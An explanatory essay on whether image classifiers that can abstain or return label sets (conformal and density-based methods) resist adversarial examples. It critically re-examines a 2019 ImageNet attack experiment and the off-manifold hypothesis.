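# Do classifiers that can abstain resist adversarial examples?

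## Adversarial examples, abstention and how results are counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) describes the standard case, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the effect in deep networks and found that the same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

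One proposed defence against adversarial examples is to let the classifier abstain. A network that must always name a class will name one even for random noise. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) presents a classifier that returns a set of labels, which can be empty. The paper predicts that attacked images would probably get either an empty set or one that still includes the true label. Testing that prediction requires deciding how to score abstentions.

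### The size and aim of an attack

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and the label "bus" would then be correct. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change, measured in a stated norm, to a perturbation budget ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels.

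The two budgets permit different changes to an image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every one of those numbers by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Shifting them all by the full eight steps gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could make the same change, or could turn a single pixel from pure black to pure white and leave the other 1,023 alone.

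A very small budget is often enough to change a classifier's label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an L∞ budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. They attributed the weakness to the way small changes add up. A simple unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction that pushes the sum toward a wrong label, the sum moves by εmn. Larger pictures have more inputs, so the same budget ε can move the sum further. Random noise of the same size does far less damage, because its effects mostly cancel.

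Daniely and Mehalel prove that even untrained convolutional networks (the usual design for images) have adversarial examples if they have random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. These examples lie at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d from the input, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is how many numbers it contains. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is about 1/55.

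Real attackers need not respect any such budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the convention because a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly also fail against real attackers, who are less constrained. Resisting attacks within the budget does not show that a classifier would resist real attackers.

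Attackers also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve when there are a thousand classes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also sorts attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its workings and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget, aim and knowledge.

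### Forced labels, rejection and sets

A typical network's final step computes a softmax output, which contains one non-negative number per class, with the numbers adding up to 1. These numbers estimate the posterior p(y|x), the probability of class y given input x, assuming x belongs to one of the known classes. A forced-label classifier returns the class with the highest number, however low that number is.

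A classifier with a reject option can return a special symbol, ⊥, instead of a class. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970 in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). In the usual form, described in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), the classifier computes a certainty score for each input and returns ⊥ when the score falls below a threshold t.

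A classifier may reject an input because it sits where the classes overlap, so that several labels are plausible (ambiguity), or because it resembles nothing in the training data (novelty). Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples under novelty, along with readings from broken sensors. This assumes that attacked images are unlike the training data, and a rejection rule that tests only for novelty will catch them only to the extent that this is true.

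A set-valued classifier returns a set of zero, one or several labels. Hechtlinger and colleagues use these sets to distinguish two kinds of doubt that a single ⊥ combines. A large set means that many classes fit the image, while an empty set means that no class fits well enough. To measure fit, their classifier estimates separately for each class how probable such an image would be among that class's members.

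### Split conformal prediction

A set-valued classifier needs a rule for how well a label must fit before it enters the set. Conformal prediction provides one. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained classifier and some labelled pictures that weren't used to train it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) works through the method with about 500 such pictures.

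1. Score each held-out picture: 1 minus the softmax output for its true class. A score near 1 means that the network all but ruled out the right answer.
2. Choose an error rate α, sort the n scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. This score is the threshold q̂. With n = 500 and α = 0.1, it is the 451st.
3. For a new picture, compute the same score for every possible label and return all the labels that score q̂ or less.

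Suppose the 451st score is 0.85. The set then includes every class with a softmax output of at least 0.15. A picture with outputs of 0.70 for "panda" and 0.20 for "bear" gets both labels. If no class reaches 0.15, the picture gets the null set.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. The procedure guarantees that, ties aside,

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

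which here means between 90% and about 90.2%. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, though a bad network pays for it with large, uninformative sets. The reason is a matter of counting. Put the new picture's true-label score together with the 500 held-out ones. If nothing distinguishes the new picture from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the order, so it lands among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90%.

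Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires the held-out pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee for exchangeable data and stresses that it is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the whole draw of data. Even without an attacker, the misses may be concentrated on hard pictures, while easy ones are covered more often than the guarantee requires.

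An attack breaks the condition because the attacker builds the image to score badly, so its rank among the calibration scores is no longer random. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) treats an attack as a distribution shift, a change between the data used for calibration and the data met in use. Coverage of 90% on clean images therefore does not guarantee any level of coverage on attacked ones.

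### Four results for an attacked image

Given an adversarial image of a panda, a set-valued classifier can return the null set, only the true label, the true label with wrong ones, or only wrong labels. The table shows an example of each, scored in three ways. The last column is for hypothetical software that acts when the set contains exactly one label and otherwise passes the case to a person.

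| Set returned | Contains the true label | Fits the 2019 claim | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } (null set) | no | yes | asks a person |
| {panda} | yes | yes | acts correctly |
| {panda, bus} | yes | yes | asks a person |
| {bus} | no | no | acts wrongly |

Everyone counts {panda} as resisting the attack and {bus} as a failure, but standards differ on the null set. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) defines the attacker's goal against a conformal classifier as excluding the true label, so a null set counts as a successful attack. Work on rejection counts the same output as a success for the system. *GAT* (2019), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, treats any perturbed image that the system rejects as "properly handled". A reader who takes a coverage figure as a measure of safety, or a rejection figure as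 a measure of coverage, will therefore count every null set in the data the wrong way.

The right convention depends on the use. A null set works well when a person is waiting to look at the picture, but it may not in a car. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. If the classifier rejects the sign, the car may be unable to proceed without human help, and the attacker has denied the service without causing a wrong label. If a filter blocks only pictures it recognises as forbidden, abstaining on a forbidden picture is a failure because the picture gets through.

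A set that contains both the true label and wrong ones raises a similar difficulty. A doctor can work with two candidate diagnoses if one of them is right. A set of 600 labels out of 1,000 probably contains the true one too, but it is almost useless to the doctor. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack designed to enlarge the set until it is uninformative. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, can remain unchanged under such an attack, so results need to include set size as well.

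A classifier can also resist an attack without detecting it. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* reports that adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels, produces CIFAR-10 models that classify more than half of attacked inputs correctly. Rejecting every attacked input would therefore discard many correct answers. The paper concludes that a rejection rule should reject inputs that the model will get wrong.

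### Static and adaptive attacks

To fool a classifier that has a rejection rule, an attacker needs a picture that gets the wrong label and is not rejected, and success depends largely on whether the attacker knows about the rule. A static attack ignores the rule and looks only for a picture that the underlying classifier mislabels, so whether the rule rejects that picture is left to chance. An adaptive attack takes the rule into account and looks for a picture that meets both conditions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack more generally as one built after the defence is completely specified, using what is known about the defence and respecting only the agreed limits, such as the budget.

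Good results against static attacks are weak evidence of robustness. They show only that the rule rejects the images the attack found. The classifier may accept and misclassify other images within the same perturbation budget, which a static attack never searches for. Carlini and colleagues call defence against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and argue that an evaluation should assume the attacker fully knows the defence, just as cryptographers assume attackers know their algorithms.

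Even an adaptive test can overestimate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they examined, although the defences' inventors had tried to test them adaptively. Robustness measured with particular attacks is only an upper limit on true robustness, because another attack might succeed where those failed. Establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

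### Robust accuracy with rejection

The clean rejection rate is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier rejects. It matters because a classifier can look safe just by rejecting many inputs. A classifier that returns ⊥ for every picture is useless, even though it never gives a wrong label under any attack.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that closes this loophole, and it is the one in which he proves the result in his title. A classifier f handles a picture x with true label y robustly at budget ε if

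f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ within distance ε of x.

Tramèr's robust accuracy with rejection is the share of pictures for which both parts hold. The program that rejects everything scores zero, because ⊥ is never the true label and so the first part fails on every picture. *GAT* also gives no credit for rejecting clean images, but it computes accuracy on clean and perturbed data separately. A program that always rejects would get 0% on clean data and 100% on perturbed data, and a reader shown only the second figure would be badly misled.

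An example with invented counts shows how much the figures can differ. A set-valued classifier is given 100 pictures, and the software from the table acts on single labels and treats any other output as a rejection. On the clean pictures, the classifier returns the true label alone 82 times, the true label with wrong ones 8 times, the null set 7 times and a single wrong label 3 times. Coverage is 90%, as a conformal guarantee might require, and the clean rejection rate is 15%.

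A static attack on all 100 pictures then produces 40 null sets, 15 sets with the true label alone, 20 that mix it with wrong labels, and 25 with a single wrong label. Coverage drops to 35%, and the software acts correctly on 15 pictures. A supporter of the 2019 claim could report 75% from the same outputs, because 75 of the 100 results are null sets or contain the true label.

Robust accuracy with rejection gives credit only for pictures that the software handled correctly when clean, of which there were 82. Suppose 17 of the 25 wrong labels fall among them. The score is then 65%, lower than 75% because ten pictures that ended in a harmless result had already failed when clean. If an adaptive attacker with the same budget finds an accepted wrong label for 52 of the 82, the score falls to 30% even though the classifier hasn't changed, and a better attacker might push it lower.

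All of these figures also depend on the rejection threshold. A stricter threshold would turn some of the 52 wrong labels into rejections, but it would also reject more clean pictures. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes an abstaining defence to plot the clean accuracy lost to rejection as the threshold varies.

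## The original claim: density-based classifiers that return the null set

Hechtlinger and colleagues estimate the class-conditional density p(x|y), or how probable the image is among members of each class, whereas most classifiers estimate the posterior p(y|x). Their argument for returning the null set and their prediction about adversarial examples both depend on this choice.

### Certainty far from the data

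Bayes' rule links the two quantities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the share of class y in the data, and p(x) is the overall probability of x, the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over every class. Dividing by p(x) makes the posteriors add up to 1. When x is improbable under every class, the rule divides one tiny number by another, and the result can be close to 1.

Suppose the input is a single number and there are two equally common classes. Values in class A follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and values in class B follow one with mean 4 and variance 1. Nearly all real inputs then lie between −3 and 7. At x = 20 the densities are

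p(20|A) = e^(−20²/2) / √(2π) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸

p(20|B) = e^(−16²/2) / √(2π) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵⁶

In practice neither class would ever produce this input. But the density for B is e⁷² times the density for A, so

p(B|20) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷²) ≈ 1 − 5 × 10⁻³².

A classifier that computes the posterior correctly is therefore more certain that 20 belongs to B than that 4 does, although 4 is the most typical value for B. The log odds for B over A are 4x − 8, which keeps growing as x increases past the data. Changing how common the classes are has little effect. If A were a million times as common as B, the log odds at 20 would drop from 72 to about 58.

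A density-based classifier tests, separately for each class, whether the input is typical of that class. To cover 99% of each class, it accepts label A for inputs within about 2.58 of 0 and label B for inputs within about 2.58 of 4.

| Input x | Posterior for B | Density-based set at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | {A} |
| 2 | 0.5 | {A, B} |
| 4 | 0.9997 | {B} |
| 20 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻³² | { } |

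Hechtlinger and colleagues show the same contrast on the Iris data, a set of flower measurements, using sepal and petal length to tell three species apart. A support vector machine, a standard forced-label classifier, assigned almost the whole plane to one species. A nearest-neighbour classifier divided the empty regions differently. Both gave their labels probabilities near one in regions with no training data, where the density-based classifier returned the null set.

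Conformal methods that threshold the posterior can also return null sets, but these signal that an input is ambiguous, rather than novel as with density-based methods. If such a method keeps every label with a posterior of at least 0.6, the input 20 gets {B} and the input 2 gets the null set. As Hechtlinger and colleagues point out, these methods are most likely to return nothing when all the classes tie, which is when the set should include every label. Earlier work on conformal classification, by Vovk and colleagues and by Sadinle and colleagues, had tried to avoid null sets.

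The two-class example also shows where the argument about attacks is incomplete. Suppose an attacker starts from an A at 0 and wants the label B. An attacker who checks only the posterior could stop anywhere to the right of 2, including at 20, where the density-based classifier returns the null set. An attacker who also checks the density will stop near 4 and get {B}. The density rule rejects inputs that lie far from every class, but not an input that the attacker has moved into the middle of the wrong class.

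A perturbation budget can prevent such a move when the densities apply directly to the input, since an attacker who can shift the input by at most 1 cannot get from 0 to 4. In the ImageNet classifier, though, the budget would limit changes to pixels, while the densities apply to numbers that a network computes from the pixels, and a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in those numbers.

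### One density estimate per class

Hechtlinger and colleagues built their main classifier for ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took Xception, a network already trained on those photographs, and removed its last layer, which picks a class. The remaining layers turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features.

1. Split the training photographs of one class into two parts and compute the features of each photograph.
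2. From the first part, build a kernel density estimate p̂(x|y). This places a small bump of probability on each photograph's position in the 2,048-dimensional feature space and averages the bumps, so that the estimate is high where many of the class's photographs lie close together.
3. Evaluate p̂(x|y) on the second part, and choose the threshold t̂_y that a share 1 − α of those photographs reach.
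4. Repeat for every class. For a new image, return C(x) = {y : p̂(x|y) ≥ t̂_y}, the set of all classes whose threshold it reaches.

The method is split conformal prediction with a density as the score and a separate threshold for each class, so the usual coverage guarantee applies. Because no class depends on any other, a user can add or remove one without retraining the rest, or set higher coverage for a class where misses are harmful.

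Because each class is estimated independently, the estimate for "collie" contains no information about sheepdogs. The two regions can therefore overlap widely, and an image in the overlap gets both labels. The paper suggests subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities from each estimate, which on the Iris data produced boundaries much like those of ordinary classifiers. The ImageNet experiment used the estimates without this subtraction.

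Estimating a density in 2,048 dimensions from roughly a thousand photographs is very hard, as Hechtlinger and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that the method doesn't need accurate densities, only a correct ranking of images from more to less typical of a class. They call this weaker requirement ordering consistency. This is a fair defence of the set sizes on ordinary photographs, but calibration doesn't test the ranking on attacked images. An estimate could rank an unusual region of feature space far too high and still pass every coverage check, and an attacker could search for such a region.

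### Behaviour on ordinary photographs

As a first check, Hechtlinger and colleagues dropped the thresholds and chose the class with the highest estimated density. This method correctly classified 72.1% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 79% for the complete Xception network. The true class was among the top five for 86.3%, compared with 94.5% for the network. The density estimates therefore keep most of the network's accuracy, even though each is made without reference to the other 999 classes.

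The results depend a good deal on the thresholds. At 50% coverage, the classifier returned an average of 2.7 labels per photograph, and it returned the null set for 25.2% of photographs. Half of the sets contained the true label, so the remaining 24.8% must have contained only wrong labels. The 2019 claim's standard for attacked images is a null set or a set that contains the true label. The classifier fails to meet that standard on about a quarter of photographs even without an attack.

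At 50% coverage, a classifier can return nearly three labels per image and still miss the right one half the time, although Xception's single guess is right 79% of the time. This happens because each class's threshold excludes half of that class's own photographs, however badly the other classes fit them. A photograph can fit its true class better than any other and still fall below that class's threshold, while passing the lower threshold of a class it fits less well.

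For one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a brain coral, the classifier returned "brain coral" and "coral reef" with α at 0.8. At the stricter setting of 0.9 it returned only "coral reef", which is wrong, and at 0.95 it returned the empty set. Tightening the thresholds shrinks the sets, but it can remove the true label before a wrong one.

The paper also prints the results for the first 20 validation photographs at α = 0.7, a setting that should cover only 30% of images. Nine got the null set and nine got a set that included the true label. The other two each got a single wrong label, "ski" for a photograph labelled "alp" and "sleeping bag" for one labelled "cradle". Both mistakes are understandable, but software that acts on single labels would have acted on them.

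We should expect larger sets from a density-based method, because thresholding the posterior gives the smallest average set for any chosen coverage, according to a proof by Sadinle and colleagues that Hechtlinger and colleagues cite. In exchange, the density-based method can return "none of these" for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, which Hechtlinger and colleagues test on several kinds of image.

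### Noise, paintings and unfamiliar faces

The easiest test used 100 images of random noise. The classifier returned the null set for every one with α set to 0.01, at which it accepts 99% of ordinary photographs under their true label. Hechtlinger and colleagues also ran the images through Inception-v4, a network that must label every image. It gave "kite" the highest average probability, 8.4%, and its top five classes together had 19.6%. Those figures are far above the 0.1% per class that an even spread would give, but they are still low. A rule that rejected any image whose top probability was under 50% would probably have rejected the noise too, so this test gives little reason to prefer densities to posteriors.

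The two approaches differ more on paintings. Inception-v4 assigned 7 of 11 Jackson Pollock paintings to a class with a probability above 50%, choosing labels such as "spider web", "poncho" and "ant". The density-based classifier returned the null set for all 11. This test used a setting more favorable to the method, α = 0.5, at which a quarter of ordinary photographs also get the null set. But if paintings got the null set at that rate, all 11 would get it only about once in four million tries.

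The third kind of image was a real photograph whose subject, Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston in their 1965 rematch, was outside the 1,000 classes. Inception-v4's top prediction was "volleyball", with a probability of 38%, and its top five predictions were all sports. The density-based classifier returned the null set for α as low as 0.55, but at that setting it also excludes the true class for more than half of ordinary photographs.

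The classifier rejected noise at 99% coverage but rejected the boxing photograph only at about 45%. An image that is unfamiliar to a person but made of familiar things (people, ropes, a crowd) is much harder to reject than noise. An adversarial example looks to a person like an ordinary photograph of a listed class, so rejecting noise is weak evidence that the classifier would reject adversarial examples.

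Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested a natural change in the data. They trained a small network to tell men from women in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with faces in a standard position. It correctly classified 96.3% of held-out CelebA portraits but only 57.7% of pictures from IMDB-Wiki, where poses vary far more. With densities over that network's features, nearly all errors on CelebA were null sets, as intended. On IMDB-Wiki, the user could choose high coverage, which gave many sets containing both labels, or low coverage, which gave fewer wrong answers and many null sets. Some answers were still wrong at both settings, and the conformal guarantee no longer applied because the new pictures came from a different source.

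How a conformal classifier reacts to unfamiliar input can also depend on the underlying network. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, researchers added increasing noise to microscope test images of cervical cells and expected the label sets to grow. The sets grew with the ResNet50 network but not with ResNet18 or EfficientNet-B0. When the researchers switched to images of bone marrow, the sets grew with EfficientNet-B0 but showed no similar trend with the other two. The study doesn't retest Hechtlinger and colleagues' claim, because it measured whether the sets grew rather than whether they were empty. But it suggests that a good result with one network's features may not carry over to another's.

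### The attack experiment

Hechtlinger and colleagues took the first 200 ImageNet validation images that the network ResNet50 classified correctly and altered them with four standard attacks from a public software library. Two of the attacks were untargeted. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and FGSM (fast gradient sign method) shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The other two, L-BFGS-B and PGD (projected gradient descent), were targeted, each aiming at a wrong class picked at random. The table gives the share of attacked images whose set contained the true label, and the share whose set contained the label the attack produced.

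| Attack | True label, 50% coverage | Attacker's label, 50% coverage | True label, 75% coverage | Attacker's label, 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (untargeted) | 51.0% | 38.5% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 49.5% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| L-BFGS-B (targeted) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| PGD (targeted) | 10.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% |

After the untargeted attacks, the set contained the true label at about the rate guaranteed for clean images. It also contained the attacker's label for 37.5% to 72% of images. Hechtlinger and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change, because an untargeted attack alters the image as little as it can and stops at the first wrong label. In the two-class example, moving an input from 1.9 to 2.1 switches a forced label from A to B, while the density-based set remains {A, B}.

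The true label kept its expected rate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. ResNet50 had classified all 200 images correctly, so they were probably easier than average, and the paper doesn't report coverage on the clean versions. Suppose a network classifies 79% of images correctly and all the covered images are among them. Overall coverage of 50% would then mean about 63% coverage on the correctly classified images, and a drop from 63% to 51% would look like no drop in the table. With only 200 images, the figures near 50% also have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

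Targeted attacks had a very different effect. At 50% coverage, L-BFGS-B removed the true label from every set, and PGD removed it from nearly nine in ten. The attackers' chosen labels were mostly absent too. Hechtlinger and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes that targeted attacks require, and say that the model mostly predicted the null set.

The table isn't enough to confirm that last statement, because it reports on only two of the 1,000 labels and gives no rate of null sets. A set that contains neither the true label nor the attacker's label may be empty, or it may contain some of the other 998. On clean photographs at 50% coverage, about half of the sets that missed the true label contained other labels. If the attacked images followed the same pattern, many of the supposed null sets would contain wrong labels other than the attacker's.

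PGD also pushed images toward its target classes, not just away from their own. On clean photographs at 50% coverage, the average set contained 2.7 labels, 0.5 correct and 2.2 wrong, with the wrong ones spread over 999 classes. A wrong class picked at random would therefore appear in about 0.2% of sets. The classes that PGD targeted appeared in 9.5%, more than forty times as often, even though the attack did not use the densities.

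### Bounds on the combined results

The 2019 claim concerns what was in each set as a whole, while the table counts each label separately. Inclusion and exclusion, the rule for counting overlapping groups, narrows down the combinations. If T is the share of sets with the true label and A the share with the attacker's label, then

T + A − 1 ≤ share with both ≤ the smaller of T and A,

share with neither = 1 − T − A + share with both,

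and no share can be less than zero. For FGSM at 75% coverage, T and A add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sets contained both labels. The same calculation for each row gives these ranges.

| Attack | Coverage | Both labels | Neither label | Attacker's label without the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 50% | 0–38.5% | 10.5–49% | 0–38.5% |
| DeepFool | 75% | 45–68% | 0–23% | 0–23% |
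| FGSM | 50% | 0–37.5% | 13–50.5% | 0–37.5% |
| FGSM | 75% | 47–72% | 0–25% | 0–25% |
| L-BFGS-B | 50% | 0% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| L-BFGS-B | 75% | 0–8% | 78.5–86.5% | 5.5–13.5% |
| PGD | 50% | 0–9.5% | 80–89.5% | 0–9.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 0–25.5% | 31.5–57% | 0–25.5% |

For untargeted attacks at 75% coverage, the claim holds up well by its own standard. At least three quarters of the sets contained the true label, and any null sets would also count as successes. At 50% coverage, about half of the sets are certain to be successes. The only certain failures in the table come from L-BFGS-B, where the attacker's label must have appeared without the true one for 3 of the 200 images at 50% coverage and for at least 11 at 75%.

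For targeted attacks, the claim depends almost entirely on how many sets were null, and that count is missing. With L-BFGS-B at 50% coverage, no set contained the true label, and 197 didn't contain the target label either. The claim could hold for anywhere from 0% to 98.5% of the images, depending on how many of those 197 sets were null.

The results would also shift at the coverage levels people normally ask for, such as 90%, because higher coverage means lower thresholds, which can only add labels to a set. At 90% coverage, the attacker's label would therefore be in at least 72% of the sets for the same FGSM images, and null sets could only become rarer. In the targeted attacks, raising coverage from 50% to 75% increased the number of images whose set contained the attacker's label from 3 to 27 for L-BFGS-B and from 19 to 51 for PGD.

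### Which network the attacks were built against

All four attacks were computed against ResNet50. The ImageNet classifier described earlier in the paper used features from Xception, and the passage on attacks doesn't say whether the densities there were based on Xception's features or ResNet50's. How to interpret the table depends on which features were used.

If the features came from Xception, the experiment tested transfer, meaning whether images made to fool one network also disturb another. The true label may then have survived the untargeted attacks because small changes tuned to ResNet50 had little effect on Xception, and a plain Xception classifier forced to give a label might also have resisted many of them. If the features came from ResNet50, the attacks targeted the same network that supplied the features for the densities, and the survival of the true label is better evidence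 for the density rule. A row showing how often Xception mislabelled the 200 attacked images would have helped to distinguish the effect of the density rule from weak transfer.

Hechtlinger and colleagues also don't state a perturbation budget, so the attacks can't be compared at equal strength. They say the targeted attacks made larger changes, so it is unclear whether the true labels disappeared because the attacks were targeted or because the changes were larger. Adding random noise of the same size to the same images would have been a useful control.

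On either reading, the attacks were static, because the paper describes none that tried to keep the estimated density of the wrong class above its threshold. The attackers are like those in the two-class example who check the posterior and may well end up at 20. None of them looks for 4, although attacks of that kind had already got past a similar kernel-density rule in a 2017 retest of ten detectors.

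## Whether attacked images lie outside the training distribution

Hechtlinger and colleagues predicted that attacked images would receive null sets because they expected those images to land where no class has much density. That expectation is based on the off-manifold hypothesis. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, called the data manifold, and the hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie just outside it. On this view, a classifier gets them wrong because its training images gave it no information about that part of the space.

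### Why most small changes leave the manifold

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly every such list looks like static when displayed. Pictures of cats differ in far fewer than 3,072 ways, such as pose, fur, lighting and background. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated from the distances between neighbouring images that the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways.

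If the manifold has 20 dimensions around a photograph and the image space has 3,072, a small step in a random direction has on average 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of its squared length along the manifold. A step of length 1 therefore moves the image about 0.08 along the manifold and 0.997 perpendicular to it.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) builds a theory on this gap between the dimension of the space and the dimension of the data, called the codimension. For CIFAR-10 it is about 3,052. To resist every attack of size ε, a classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the data manifold. The tube has all 3,072 dimensions, though the manifold has only 20. Where the manifold is roughly flat, doubling the tube's radius multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁵², a number with more than 900 digits. The training images all lie on the manifold, so a network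 can fit them perfectly and still be wrong in much of the tube.

Codimension explains why there is so much room for errors off the manifold, but not why the boundary between two labels should pass so close to ordinary photographs. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation based on how networks train. In their simplest example, red and blue training points form a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a three-dimensional box. The network they trained placed its boundary almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed just below the red points and just above the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between the squares. Bending the boundary slightly up or down is easier than building walls, and the training loss does not penalise it.

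An attacker who starts from a red point can then take a short vertical step through the dimple instead of travelling to the nearest blue square. This would also explain why the change that turns "cat" into "guacamole" looks like faint noise rather than faint guacamole, since the step is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which photographs of guacamole lie.

However, an image can be off the manifold without having been attacked. By the calculation above, harmless random noise moves an image off the manifold just as clearly as an attack of the same size. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that lenses and file compression also distort natural images, which makes it very hard to tell whether a given photograph is on the manifold.

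### From the hypothesis to a rejection rule

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) argues that a generative classifier should resist many attacks if adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Such a classifier models p(x|y), as Hechtlinger and colleagues' does, and can reject inputs that are improbable under the model. But the evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis supports three different claims, and only one of them is enough for this rejection rule to work.

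The weakest claim is that attacked images differ from clean ones as a group, so a statistical test could tell a large batch of attacked images from a large batch of clean ones. A stronger claim is that attacked images are individually detectable, meaning that some test can pick out a single attacked image without also flagging many clean ones. The density-based classifier requires a different property, low feature density, which means that each attacked image is improbable under every wrong class, as measured in the features the classifier computes.

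A batch of attacked images can differ on average from clean images even when the difference is too small to identify any single image as attacked. A difference that is clear in the pixels may also be lost in the features. In that case, a program that uses the pixels could detect the attack, but a density estimate based on the features would not.

### Experiments in which the manifold is known

Nobody can check directly whether an altered photograph has left the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by generating their own images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated within fixed limits. They attacked a classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and then searched for the legitimate image nearest to each of 4,377 adversarial examples. It was almost always the original, so the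 attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the distance back was essentially the full size of the perturbation. The search kept the letter and font fixed, so it could not show whether an attacked "A" had come close to a "B".

Kindermans and Staats went further and asked how much less effective an attack is if it has to stay on the manifold. Their Squiggles images are 60-by-60-pixel drawings of a single curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program uses hidden parameters to draw each curve through 100 points, so at most 200 coordinates determine all 3,600 pixels. The program can also compute the correct label for any curve. This matters because an attacker who changes the parameters may make the curve cross itself, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer.

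Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million such drawings, about 55 times the size of ImageNet. They then attacked it with a pixel attack, which could change any pixel within an L2 budget of 0.15, small enough that the change is very hard to see. They also used an on-manifold attack, which could change only the hidden parameters, so every image it produced was a genuine drawing of a curve.

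| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Standard training, pixel attack | 12.86% |
| Standard training, strongest on-manifold attack | 94.8% |
| Training with added noise, pixel attack | 92.84% |

The pixel attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to about 87%, while the on-manifold attack raised it to only about 5%. The two budgets can't be compared directly, because one is measured in pixels and the other in hidden parameters. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%, so the weaker effect was not simply due to a small budget. Beyond a certain size, the attack turned the drawing into a different curve that was often easier to classify.

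The remaining on-manifold errors were also more excusable, because many were on drawings where even a person would have trouble seeing whether the curve crossed itself. The pixel attack worked on easy drawings as well as hard ones.

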